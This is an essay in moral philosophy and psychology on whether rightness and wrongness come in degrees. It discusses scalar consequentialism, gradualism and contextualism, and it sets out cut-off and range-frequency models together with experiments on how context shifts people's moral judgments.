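Rob Lawlor makes the separate point that rightness could be all or nothing even if it depended entirely on how much good an act does. The length of a long jump comes in degrees, but winning the competition does not, even though the lengths determine who wins. Norcross would still ask why a utilitarian should care which act is right rather than how much good each act does.

That question has force only for people who think that consequences are all that matter. A promise is either kept or broken, and someone who thinks promises matter in themselves can see an important difference between keeping one and breaking it, even if the consequences are almost the same. Norcross recognises this and addresses his argument to people attracted to consequentialism. His argument therefore gives Hurka, who relies on Ross's duties, little reason to give up the line between permissible and wrong acts.

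Even a consequentialist may have room for a line between permissible and impermissible acts. McElwee points out that satisficers can rank every act from best to worse, as Norcross does, and still count some of them as impermissible. The line may be fuzzy, like the line between bald and not bald. A moderately affluent person who gives away half their income clearly does enough, and one who gives very little clearly does not, though nobody can say whether the line is at 8% or 10%. McElwee suggests that we locate it roughly by asking how little a typical person would have to give to deserve blame.

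### Guidance, demands and blame

Lawlor and Lang object that a ranking of acts doesn't tell anyone what to do. But people can choose by comparing options, as shoppers do with coats, and a ranking can guide them better than a verdict of right or wrong. In an example from Sinhababu, Aaron asks Mohua how to get to the airport. Mohua says that the subway is best, a cab is fine, walking is a bad idea and stealing a car is a terrible one. If Mohua could only name the right option and call the rest wrong, Aaron would learn less, because taking a cab would be in the same category as stealing a car. McElwee, a critic of scalar consequentialism, agrees that rankings guide action and compares them to those in a consumer magazine, where a reader who can't afford the best car still wants to know which is second best.

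McElwee finds a different problem much more serious. The claim that a passer-by must save a drowning child implies that saving the child is the best option, and also that someone who walks away would deserve other people's anger and ought to feel guilty. A ranking of acts, however detailed, leaves out the second implication because it contains no judgments about how people should feel.

Norcross had rejected defining a wrong act as one that deserves blame or punishment. For a utilitarian, punishing someone is an act like any other, so whether to do it depends on the consequences. Suppose Agnes has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do some good, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong.

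McElwee replies that this confuses acts of blame with feelings of blame. Rebuking a mafia boss may be a terrible idea if it is likely to get you killed, but outrage at what the boss has done is still fitting. Whether outrage is fitting doesn't depend on whether it does any good, just as whether a belief is justified doesn't depend on whether it is useful. This seems right, so the case of Agnes doesn't break the link between wrongness and blame. But it requires consequentialists to accept that something other than consequences can justify a feeling.

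In *Degrees and Demands* (2025), Mason argues that moral reasons sometimes make an act obligatory. A doctor can describe the options to an adult patient and leave the decision to them, even when one option is clearly better. But if the patient is an unconscious child whom an operation would almost certainly save, the doctor must operate, and the parents may not refuse. Mason thinks good reasons alone don't explain the difference, since the adult may have equally good reasons to accept treatment.

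But Mason also thinks that demands come in degrees. A parent may tell a child "you must do your homework tonight" and mean it, but with much less force than "you must not accept friend requests from strangers". So whether morality makes demands is a separate question from whether there is a sharp line between right and wrong. Someone could deny that there is such a line and still think that morality makes demands, which would grow weaker as acts became less bad.

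Norcross has replied that the reasons to save the child may be far stronger than the reasons not to, and that very strong reasons can feel like commands. It may also be useful for a society to treat some reasons as commands and to blame people who ignore them. That could explain why people have the idea of a moral demand. But this explanation makes moral demands depend on whether the practice is useful, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a callous person deserves blame even when blaming them does no good.

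### "Right" and "wrong" as words like "tall"

Norcross accepts that people can go on using the words "right" and "wrong". On the account in *Morality by Degrees*, which McElwee quotes, an act is right if it is "at least as good as the appropriate alternative", and the conversation determines which alternative that is. Suppose someone could rescue up to ten people from a burning building, at growing risk to themselves, and rescues seven. People who expect ordinary courage can truly call this right, while committed maximisers, who expect the best possible act, may be speaking truly when they call it wrong.

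In Sinhababu's milder version of this idea, an act can really be right, just as a building can really be tall, but its rightness consists only in having good enough consequences. Toby, who gives 40% of his income to charity, acts rightly compared with what most people do. But if he is choosing between giving 40% and 50%, and would lose only some personal comforts by giving more, Sinhababu thinks it is somewhat tempting to say that only giving 50% is right.

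This treatment fits the fact that some acts are further apart morally than others. Sinhababu describes Betsy, who promised to see a documentary with her friend Daniel but stays at home and plays video games. She could also have burgled his house during the film or blown up the cinema. Keeping the promise is right and breaking it is wrong, but these two acts are much closer to each other morally than breaking the promise is to the bombing. If we had only the words "right" and "wrong", we could not express the larger difference.

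It is more doubtful that the line between permissible and wrong moves with the conversation. McElwee judges Toby's giving 40% to be permissible and admirable, and noticing that giving 50% would be even better doesn't change that verdict. McElwee also worries that if the line did move, people could make morality less demanding for themselves by not thinking about better options.

Norcross accepts some uncomfortable consequences of the contextualist view. If two followers of the novelist Ayn Rand discuss one of her books while children drown in a pond beside them, one might truly say, by the standard of their conversation, that it is permissible to carry on talking. Norcross adds that it is true in every context that saving the children would be far better. But an outsider who tells them "that's wrong" surely contradicts them, whereas on this account the outsider may only be using a different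 standard.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify both the context and the appropriate alternative, and proposes a related view that avoids these difficulties. Norcross responds that we manage well enough with the word "tall". Two people can agree on a basketball player's exact height but disagree about whether he is tall, because they have different ideas of how tall such players usually are. The comparison explains how such a disagreement can arise, but not why, in the moral case, each side thinks the other is mistaken about what people owe to the children in the pond.

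### Acts that are partly right and partly wrong

Peterson's gradualism is a claim about the verdict on a single act. It is easiest to see when two things matter and no available act is best in both respects. In Peterson's example, the two things are total wellbeing and equality, and someone must choose among three acts that affect Alice and Bob.

| Act | Alice's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing | Total | Difference between them |
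|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Act A produces the most wellbeing but distributes it very unequally. Act C gives both people nothing, so it is perfectly equal. Act B comes within one point of the best on both wellbeing and equality. Because no act is best in every respect, Peterson's theory makes all three somewhat right and somewhat wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, B might be right to degree 0.99, and A and C to degree 0.5. Hurka could also say B is the best choice, but would then call A and C wrong and ask how serious each wrong is.

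In this example, C comes out as half right even though it leaves both people with nothing, when B would leave one with 50 and the other with 49. Equality may be one good thing about C, but it is hard to see how that makes choosing C half right. The exact figures are only illustrative, and Peterson could give equality less weight, but C will still be partly right as long as being best in one respect makes an act partly right.

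One can also accept that wellbeing and equality both matter without accepting degrees of rightness. *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness* (2016) distinguishes these two parts of Peterson's theory. A judge in a cookery competition may care about both taste and presentation and still name one winner. In the same way, someone could weigh wellbeing against equality and conclude that B is right and the other two acts are wrong. Peterson makes a related point about value. *The Magic Flute* is good because of its music and somewhat bad because of its weak libretto, but this shows only that goodness comes in degrees. Gradualism requires the further claim that the conflict between considerations remains in the final verdict on the act.

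One argument that wrongness is a matter of degree is that the all-or-nothing view commits its defenders to "deontic leaps", or abrupt changes from right to wrong. *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism* (2016) defends that view, which is the standard one, against this charge. Hurka's mixed view shows that a leap need not count against a theory, since some people will think that a killing that falls just short of being permissible is a grave wrong. A leap is harder to justify when only a slight difference in wellbeing is at stake.

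Being somewhat wrong is also different from being a borderline case of wrongness. In an example from Tom Dougherty that Peterson discusses, making noise at a party is clearly not wrong at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but at midnight it is indeterminate whether it is wrong. A gradualist can instead say that some acts definitely have a third status between right and wrong, with a clear boundary on each side. Being somewhat wrong also does not mean that we are unsure whether the act is wrong, since Peterson thinks an act may be partly wrong even when there is nothing left to find out.

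Peterson hopes that such verdicts could soften disputes like the one over abortion, where some abortions might be somewhat right and somewhat wrong. A person deciding whether to have an abortion would still need to know what to do. If the answer is to choose the option that is right to the highest degree, gradualism guides action in much the same way as a ranking from better to worse. Gradualism adds a claim about the moral status of the act, which Peterson supports partly with surveys of how people use the words "right" and "wrong".

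### Comparing degrees across situations

It is easier to say which of one person's options is more wrong than to compare acts by different people in different circumstances. Ted Lockhart proposed that one act has a greater degree of rightness than another if it would be right and the other wrong when those were the only two options. This ranks the options in a single choice, but it doesn't measure how much they differ in rightness. It also defines degrees of rightness using the ordinary all-or-nothing notion of rightness.

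Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, pointed out that Lockhart's definition can't compare acts in different situations. The lunch promise shows why this is a problem. Breaking the promise would be right if the only alternative were murder, but we can't infer from this how wrong it is to break it for no good reason.

Assigning numbers to the options in each choice doesn't solve the problem unless the numbers are on the same scale in every choice. Suppose one person saves nine people and could have saved ten, while another saves one and could have saved two. The two acts are equally bad if we count how many more people each could have saved, which is one in both cases. The second act is worse if we measure that shortfall as a proportion of what was possible, since it is 50% for the second person and 10% for the first. Comparing the good they did also makes the second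 act worse, but for a different reason, which is that the first person saved nine times as many people.

Hurka rejects the proportional measure because it would make giving a child one sweet instead of two, which falls short by half, more serious than saving six people instead of ten, which falls short by two-fifths. Hurka's own comparisons use the strengths of duties, which are meant to stay the same from one situation to another. Hurka says, for example, that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. Such a claim requires a scale with measurable distances between duties and a true zero, not just a ranking. Hurka thinks our intuitions give us rough measures of this kind, but if they give us only a ranking, it is meaningless to say that one duty is ten times as strong as another.

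### Perceived harm as a continuum

None of these philosophical theories directly predicts how people will answer a question about wrongness. The closest psychological counterpart is Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) proposes that people judge an act by how closely it resembles a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. In their theory, people perceive harm intuitively and as a continuum, and the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral they judge it to be.

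Murder fits the template very well, since the intention is plain and the victim loses everything. Car theft fits it less well, and a broken lunch promise hardly at all. But Schein and Gray think that condemnation depends not only on harm but also on whether the act violates a norm and how bad it makes people feel. A norm violation could be all or nothing even if harm and bad feeling come in degrees.

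Because the theory concerns perceived harm, it can also cover acts that seem to have no victim. Schein and Gray argue that people who condemn such acts tend to see harm in them, for instance to the wrongdoer's soul or to society. They think that judging an act immoral also leads people to perceive more harm in it. This makes the theory harder to test, because if people rate an act as both very harmful and very wrong, the perceived harm may have led them to condemn it, or they may have condemned it first and seen the harm afterwards.

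A better test is to vary only how much harm the same kind of act does. If perceived harm is the main influence on condemnation, a theft of $200 should seem somewhat worse than a theft of $100, and condemnation should rise without a sudden jump at the point where people begin to call an act forbidden. Dosage experiments, which vary the amount or frequency of a wrong, can check this prediction. A jump would be evidence against a purely graded account but would fit a mixed view like Hurka's, on which crossing the line from permissible to forbidden itself makes a difference.

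## The view that people set a cut-off on a graded scale

According to the cut-off view, people sense that some acts are worse than others, but they make an all-or-nothing judgment by calling an act forbidden if it seems worse than a certain point. The passenger's refusal to give up the plane seat doesn't seem bad enough to be forbidden. The broken lunch promise seems slightly worse than the cut-off, and the car theft and the murder seem much worse.

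On this view, if an act is forbidden, anything worse must be forbidden too. "Worse" has to mean worse overall, because most people permit diverting a trolley towards one person, which kills someone, but not breaking a lunch promise, which kills nobody. A defender can say that diverting the trolley isn't bad overall because it saves five people. But if the only evidence for this is that people permit it, no verdict could count against the view. Testing the view requires a measure of badness that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as ratings or comparisons. Even then, a defender has to account for acts that people judge wrong but permitted.

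### A noisy sense of badness

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days. The cut-off view can allow for this by treating the sense of badness as noisy. Let *s* be how bad an act seems to someone on average, *e* a random error that changes from one occasion to the next, and *c* the cut-off. The person calls the act forbidden when

*s* + *e* > *c*

If the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, the probability of this is

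*P*(forbidden) = Φ((*s* − *c*)/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. What matters is how far the act is from the cut-off compared with the size of the noise. The table measures that distance in units of *σ*.

| Distance beyond the cut-off | Chance of "forbidden" | Chance of opposite verdicts on two occasions | Chance of "forbidden" if the cut-off drops by half a unit |
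|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| −1 | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% | 93% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% | 99% |

If this view is right, people should be inconsistent about acts near the cut-off and consistent about acts far from it. Lowering the cut-off should also change verdicts mostly for acts near it. It doesn't change *s*, so the acts keep their order from least to most bad.

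The formula doesn't include time, so predicting slow answers requires another assumption. Suppose people consult their noisy sense repeatedly until the average is clearly on one side of the cut-off, say by two standard errors. The number of readings then quadruples each time the distance halves, so an act at a distance of 2 needs one reading, an act at 1 needs four, and an act at ½ needs sixteen.

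People who are unsure which all-or-nothing rule is correct would also give slow and inconsistent answers, though, so such answers would not show that the cut-off view is right. A better test is whether the line moves when people see other cases. If people are merely unsure about a fixed rule, reading about a few murders shouldn't make them more tolerant of theft.

Some evidence about the noise comes from *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), in which 81 undergraduates rated sixteen misdeeds on a nine-point scale from "not particularly bad or wrong" to "extremely evil". Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 1.2, and poisoning a neighbour's dog because its barking is a nuisance averaged about 8. The students disagreed most about acts rated between these two, such as giving money to a cause one doesn't believe in to escape criticism.

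Part of that pattern comes from the ends of the scale, since nobody can rate the dime below 1. Birnbaum therefore used a method by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone that estimates how widely each act's values would scatter on a scale without ends. The estimated scatter was 1.81 for the dime and 1.00 for the poisoned dog, so the noise seems to be larger for mild acts. But this is scatter between people, so it includes lasting differences of opinion as well as momentary error.

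When the noise differs between acts, the share of people who call an act forbidden is not always a reliable guide to how bad they think it is. Suppose one act has an average badness of 0 and a noise of 1.8, another has an average badness of 0.5 and a noise of 1, and the cut-off is at 3. People will call the first act forbidden about 5% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time, although the second is worse.

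### Where the line falls

Some moral theories also have a cut-off on a scale of value. Maximizing consequentialists set it at the best available act, and satisficers set it lower.

Suppose someone can choose between acts that produce 2, 5 and 9 units of wellbeing. A maximizer permits only the act worth 9. A satisficer who requires at least 4 units also permits the act worth 5. If an act worth 12 becomes available, the maximizer forbids the act worth 9, although nothing about that act has changed. The satisficer's cut-off stays at 4 if it is a fixed amount. If it is instead, say, half of the most wellbeing available, it rises from 4.5 to 6, and the act worth 5 becomes forbidden.

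A cut-off that shifts with the options open to the person being judged is quite defensible, as Berker's example of the half-effective drug shows. It is much harder to defend a cut-off that shifts with the other acts the judge has been reading about, since those acts were never options for that person.

The usual objection to drawing a line on a scale is that its position is arbitrary, as in Norcross's complaint about requiring people to give 10% of their income rather than 9%. Maximizers can answer that the top of the scale is a special point, but their view makes morality very demanding, since it forbids almost everything people do mainly for their own pleasure. Satisficers can't give this answer, because any reason for requiring 4 units seems to be nearly as good a reason for requiring 3.9.

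McElwee's suggestion that the line is fuzzy makes choosing a precise number less of a problem, but one can still ask why the fuzzy region isn't a little higher. Another reply is that groups need a shared line, so any of several lines would do as long as everyone uses the same one. This reply works well for speed limits. The need for a shared line gives people a reason to respect one once it exists, but it doesn't show that acts just on either side of the line differed morally beforehand.

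The more promising reply is that something other than the scale determines where the line is, such as how much people can reasonably demand of each other or, as McElwee proposes, what deserves blame. The line is then no longer arbitrary, but the theory needs an account of reasonable demands or of blame, and the scale of badness no longer explains permissibility by itself.

None of this counts against the cut-off view as a psychological theory. People have cut-offs for "tall" and "hot" even though those cut-offs are arbitrary. But if the cut-off can be anywhere, the theory will fit almost any set of verdicts. To be testable, it has to predict where the cut-off will be, or at least which way it will move.

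### Borderline cases

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield describes a series of abortions in which the age of the foetus differs from one case to the next by a day, a minute or even a second. Many people think that abortion is permissible very early in pregnancy and wrong very late, at least without a serious medical reason, so for them the verdict has to change somewhere in the series. Yet it is hard to believe that any single day makes the difference, and if none does, then an abortion at the end of the series is permissible if one at the start is.

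The noisy cut-off model explains why people can't point to the day where their judgment changes. Suppose the noise in someone's sense of badness is as large as the difference that ten days make. Moving one day along the series then changes the chance that they answer "forbidden" by at most four percentage points. If asked about each case on separate occasions, they would nearly always say "allowed" in the early cases, give mixed answers across a range of about forty days, and nearly always say "forbidden" after that.

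The model doesn't require a precise line in the person's head either. If the cut-off also wobbles from one occasion to the next, independently of the sense of badness, the two sources of noise simply add up:

*σ*² = *σ*ₛ² + *σ*ᶜ²

where *σ*ₛ is the noise in the sense of badness and *σ*ᶜ the noise in the cut-off. The verdicts look the same whichever source the noise comes from.

This describes the wavering but doesn't settle which abortions are permissible. People could waver in the same way whether there is an exact line that nobody can find, no fact of the matter in borderline cases, or a third status of the kind Peterson defends. Also, someone who asks whether an abortion at a certain stage is permissible isn't asking how consistently they would answer.

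People can disagree about where to put the cut-off or about how to order the cases. Two people may agree that the age of the foetus is what matters but place the line a month apart. If one of them cares mainly about the woman's circumstances instead, they order the abortions differently. The cut-off view describes the first disagreement well, but it can represent the second only by giving each person a different scale.

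### The same misdeeds in a mild list and a severe one

In 1968 the psychologist Allen Parducci published an experiment on whether people's judgment of an act depends on the other acts listed with it. As *The Spatial Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (Rowbotham 1970) describes it, students rated acts by their own values, using five categories from "not particularly bad or wrong" to "extremely evil". Half received a list that included twelve fairly mild acts, such as cheating at solitaire and playing poker on Sunday. The others received a list that included twelve much nastier ones, such as murdering one's mother without provocation and using guns on striking workers.

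Six acts appeared in both lists, including bawling out servants in public, pocketing a tip that the previous customer left for the waitress, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog. Students judged these six more leniently in the severe list. On a scale where 4 meant "seriously wrong", for example, poisoning the dog averaged 4.19 among the mild acts and 3.65 among the severe ones.

The students rated how wrong the acts were, but nobody asked them whether the acts were allowed. Presumably hardly any of them thought that a longer list of horrific acts made it permissible to poison a dog. The experiment shows that ratings depend on context, as the cut-off view requires, but it doesn't show that anyone came to see a forbidden act as allowed.

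Rowbotham adapted the experiment by keeping the six acts and varying where people rated them. Of 175 students in Vancouver, 86 did the rating on a street corner in the city's Skid Row and 89 did it in a small park surrounded by mansions. Judgments differed significantly between the two places. Both groups rated the same short list, so comparison with other items on it can't explain the difference. The students described their surroundings in writing before rating the acts, which may have made the place matter more to them than it usually would.

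### How range and rank produce a judgment

Parducci explained results of this kind with range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have in mind, and partly by how many of those items it exceeds. The formula, as Parducci gives it in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, is

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

Here *J* is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *R* is the proportion of the range below the item, and *F* is the item's rank, expressed as the proportion of other items below it. The weight *w* determines how much the range matters compared with the rank.

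Take an act with a severity of 4. In a mild list with severities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it lies three-quarters of the way up the range and exceeds three of the four other acts. With equal weights, its score is

½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.75

In a severe list with severities 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, the same act lies only one-sixth of the way up the range and exceeds one of the four others. Its score is now

½ × 0.167 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.21

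If people forbid every act with a score above 0.5, they will forbid this act in the mild list and allow it in the severe one.

| Severity of the act | Score in the mild list | Score in the severe list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | – |
| 7 | – | 0.58 |
| 8 | – | 0.79 |
| 9 | – | 1 |

Within each list the scores rise with severity, so the order of the acts stays the same, and the cut-off stays at a score of 0.5. But the severity that corresponds to this cut-off is 3 in the mild list and somewhere between 4 and 7 in the severe one. This lets the cut-off view predict which way that severity will move, which it could not do before.

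The cut-off can move even if the mildest and worst acts stay the same. In a list with severities 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the act with severity 5 scores 0.5. If a 2 and a 3 replace the 3 and the 7, severe acts become rarer. The act with severity 5 is still halfway up the range, but it now exceeds three of the four others instead of two, so its score rises to 0.625. The prediction is that people judge moderately bad acts more harshly when very bad ones become rare.

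The theory has predicted ratings well when the amounts are easy to measure. In one of Parducci's experiments, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, with the larger sums more common, and another won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller sums more common. Both groups won 14 cents per card on average. With equal weights, the theory predicts average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, and the actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4.

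However, the theory has absurd consequences when applied literally to permissibility. The least bad act in any list scores 0 and the worst scores 1, so someone who read a list of five massacres would have to permit the smallest, and someone who read a list of five trivial lapses would have to forbid the worst. People bring standards from outside the experiment, which may be why the poisoned dog's rating fell by only about half a category even though the severe list included murder.

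### When unethical proposals become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether the cut-off moves, using a question much closer to permissibility. They had 84 Harvard students act as a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments, one at a time. Other people had already rated whether each experiment should be allowed, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical.

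An ethical proposal was to have participants list the cities they would most like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give them a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead. An unethical one was to have them lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share of unethical proposals began to fall after the first 96, from a third to about 4%. The first group rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the beginning, while the second group rejected more of them at the end. Range-frequency theory predicts a shift in this direction, and the shift occurred among proposals near the cut-off, as the noisy cut-off model predicts.

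The same thing happened with simpler judgments. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. The shift in the dots task persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid some of them for it. They did not try warnings or payments with the research proposals, so it is unclear whether people could hold a moral standard steady if they had a reason to.

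Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the proposals task with 60 younger and 60 older adults. Levari was one of the researchers, so the replication wasn't fully independent. The shift appeared again in the younger group, where the share who would refuse a proposal about a third of the way up the scale of ethicality rose from 33% to 50% as unethical proposals became rarer. In the older group, whose average age was 70, the shift was too small to be statistically significant.

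Older participants took about 2.4 seconds longer on each proposal. Devine and colleagues suggest that the extra time may weaken the influence of earlier proposals, or that older people may try harder to judge accurately. Either explanation would limit what the result implies about ordinary life, where moral judgments are often hours or months apart.

A model by Robert Wilson explains the shift without any lasting change in people's standards. The chance of calling a proposal unethical depends on the proposal itself and on fading memories of earlier proposals and answers. Earlier proposals push the judgment in the opposite direction, so a run of harmless ones makes the next look worse. People also tend to repeat their earlier answers, which makes the shift smaller. In this model, the cut-off moves a little with every proposal, and it drifts when most of these movements are in the same direction.

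The shift is also the opposite of what a judge who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would do. Suppose acceptable proposals have an average badness of 0, unethical ones have an average of *d*, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a share *π* of the proposals is unethical, the cut-off that produces the fewest errors is

*c* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln((1 − *π*)/*π*)

With *d* = 2, this gives a cut-off of 1 when half of the proposals are unethical and about 2.6 when only 4% are. A doubtful proposal is more likely to be acceptable when unethical ones are rare, so an accurate judge should become more reluctant to reject it, but the students became more willing to do so.

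Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, found that a small neural network behaved like the accurate judge. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through training. On a test in which that category was rare, the network classified nearly all of the common items correctly but only 61% of the rare ones. Training for accuracy was evidently not enough to produce the human pattern.

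Albrecht and Spektor also discuss a later study in which Levari made the rare category more extreme as it became rarer. The shift became smaller or disappeared, as range-frequency theory predicts. In the list with severities 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the act with a severity of 5 scored 0.625. If the worst act has a severity of 17 instead of 9, the act with a severity of 5 is only a quarter of the way up the range, and its score returns to 0.5.

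The other finding fits the theory less well. When people judge body size, the shift seems to occur for women's bodies but not for men's. Range and rank work the same way whatever the items are, so they can't explain the difference. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that media stereotypes may be involved. If existing beliefs can block the shift for men's bodies, firm moral convictions might block it for some kinds of act.

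### Whether opinions change or only answers

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that anyone's view of what is permissible has changed. The students who read about matricide may have thought poisoning a dog was just as bad as the other students did, but saved the top categories for worse acts. According to range-frequency theory, ratings partly reflect a tendency to use each part of the response scale equally often, which seems more like a habit of answering questionnaires than a moral standard.

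*Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) provides the best evidence for this reply, although the experiment was about exams. Most of the 160 undergraduates rated the overall performance of imaginary students from two exam scores. Some saw a class in which most students had done badly, and others saw one in which most had done well. The same pair of scores received a higher rating in the weaker class.

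With two exams, Mellers and Birnbaum could find out where the context had its effect. Suppose scores of 5, 15 and 25 give impressions worth 0, 6 and 8 in one class and 0, 2 and 8 in the other. A student with 15 on both exams would beat a student with 5 and 25 by 12 to 8 in the first class, but lose by 8 to 4 in the second. If the context affected only the final step from an overall impression to a rating, the students would rank in the same order in both classes. Mellers and Birnbaum found that the estimated impressions were nearly identical in the two classes and that only the final step had changed.

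This result supports the cut-off view in one respect, since the ordering stays fixed while the answers change. But it also fits the sceptic's account. The model has only one step between the sense of badness and the answer, so a change in what someone thinks permissible and a change in how they use the word "reject" would both appear at that step.

Context may sometimes also affect the impressions. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged how similar colours were to one another, and their judgments depended on whether both kinds of colour were equally common or one kind made up 90% of the set. They weren't putting the colours into categories, so a habit of using labels evenly can't explain the change. Whether the same holds for wrongdoing is unknown.

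People also use ratings to show what kind of person they are. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. Participants who judged the lesser of two wrongs first readily condemned the worse one more. Those who judged the worse one first often condemned both equally, partly because calling a wrong less bad can look like making excuses for it. This reluctance would reduce the leniency in Parducci's severe list, so a wish to look good is unlikely to explain that leniency.

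The sceptic's reply is more convincing for Parducci's students than for the mock ethics board. A phrase like "seriously wrong" has no fixed place on a five-point scale, and someone can reasonably use it more sparingly when the acts being rated include murders. "Reject" is less flexible, because it means the experiment should not go ahead. But the students on the mock board knew that no real experiment depended on their answer, and some may have felt that a reviewer who approves everything isn't doing the job.

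Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving the verdicts consequences or by asking students to reconsider earlier cases. A student who now thinks the itching experiment is impermissible should want to withdraw an approval given an hour earlier, while a student who was only sorting the current set of cases would have no reason to.

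## The view that permissibility and wrongness are separate judgments

If permissibility and wrongness are separate judgments, an act can be both allowed and wrong. Whether it is allowed depends on rules and on what people have a right to do, while whether it is wrong depends on the person's reasons and on the character the act reveals. On this view, the passenger who won't give up the plane seat can be right to say "I'm allowed to sit here", and the newlyweds can also be right to answer "yes, but it's wrong of you". On the cut-off view, both remarks are about where the refusal lies on a single scale of badness.

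Defenders of this view think an act can be morally wrong and still be morally permitted. This is a stronger claim than saying that an act can be bad without being forbidden.

### Bad to do but not forbidden

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not required, such as volunteering at an animal shelter. Suberogatory acts, such as the passenger's refusal, are bad to do but not forbidden. Failing to do something supererogatory is usually no fault, since nobody acts badly just by not volunteering. But sometimes the failure is suberogatory. A tourist who asks for directions has no right to an answer, yet it seems bad to walk off without saying a word.

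Murray and colleagues adapted four stories from Driver's work on the suberogatory, including the one about the plane seat. In another, Alex has severe kidney failure and needs a transplant. Alex's cousin Jamie is the only known compatible donor but does not offer a kidney. In the third, Sam mows the lawn early on a Sunday because doing it later would be inconvenient, knowing that the noise will probably wake the neighbours. In the last, an office worker wins a trip to Disney World and claims it without much wanting it, when the money could have gone to hurricane relief. In all four stories, the person is deciding what to do with something that belongs to them.

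Murray and colleagues appeal to autonomy to explain why an act can be permissible and still wrong. We can ask people to be generous or grateful, but part of the point of thanking someone is that the thanks are voluntary. The newlyweds can therefore plead with the passenger for the seat, and blame the passenger for refusing, but they can't demand it the way people can demand that others not steal or kill.

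If this is right, it creates a problem for McElwee's suggestion that we find the line between permissible and impermissible acts by asking what deserves blame. The passenger would deserve some blame for a permissible act.

A critic can reply that the passenger is selfish but does nothing wrong. Selfish people often do permissible things, and "that's wrong of you" may be a loose way of saying "that's mean of you". The reply is reasonable as philosophy. Researchers can test whether it describes how most people use the words by asking about wrongness as well as badness.

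### The same acts rated for wrongness and permissibility

Murray and colleagues ran four experiments, the first in two versions, with 1,438 participants in total. In Experiment 1a, 311 people read about suberogatory acts and their supererogatory counterparts, such as giving up a seat. They rated how good, how permissible and how obligatory each act was, using a separate slider from 0 to 100 for each. The researchers then measured the ratings relative to 53.5, the average of all ratings in the experiment.

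On average, participants rated suberogatory acts 17 points to the bad side of the centre on one scale and 9 points to the permissible side on another. But "bad" can describe anything, so Experiment 1b replaced "good or bad" with "right or wrong". Experiment 2 added two stories in which someone could suffer serious harm. In one, a woman wakes up in hospital connected to an injured stranger who will probably die unless she stays connected for a month. She unplugs herself. In the other, a man with a well refuses to share his water with a town in a drought.

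| Experiment | Participants | Average for suberogatory acts: bad or wrong | Average for suberogatory acts: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 311 | 17.1 points towards "bad" | 8.6 points |
| 1b | 318 | 8.0 points towards "wrong" | 13.0 points |
| 2 | 316 | 16.1 points towards "bad" | 14.3 points |
| 3 | 237 | 8.3 points towards "wrong" | 23.0 points |

Experiment 4, with 256 participants, produced the same pattern. The acts were about twice as far from the centre when people rated badness as when they rated wrongness. This gives the critic some support, since people seem readier to call the passenger's refusal bad than wrong. But different groups gave the two ratings, using differently labelled sliders, and the average was on the "wrong" side each time.

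Participants rated keeping the raffle prize and donating it as equally permissible, but donating it as better. In the kidney story, however, they rated refusing to donate as both worse and less permissible than donating. If Jamie has the right to decide, the two choices should be equally permissible. Either some participants thought that Jamie had to donate, or participants' disapproval of the refusal lowered their permissibility ratings.

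### Rights and character

Murray and colleagues used the last two experiments to investigate what each judgment depends on. In Experiment 3, participants also rated how far the person had a right to act that way. In Experiment 4, they instead rated whether the act was something a good or a bad person would do. The researchers then estimated how well these ratings predicted the other ratings. The table gives the coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A coefficient near zero means that a rating added little to the prediction once the model included other ratings.

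| Predictor | Effect on permissibility ratings | Effect on rightness or wrongness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived right to do the act | 4.2 (2.8 to 5.7) | −0.2 (−1.4 to 1.0) |
| Perceived character | 1.5 (−0.9 to 3.9) | 7.5 (5.5 to 9.5) |

This is the study's best evidence that people base the two judgments on different things. If "wrong" and "impermissible" were two labels for one feeling of disapproval, rights and character should predict both ratings about equally well.

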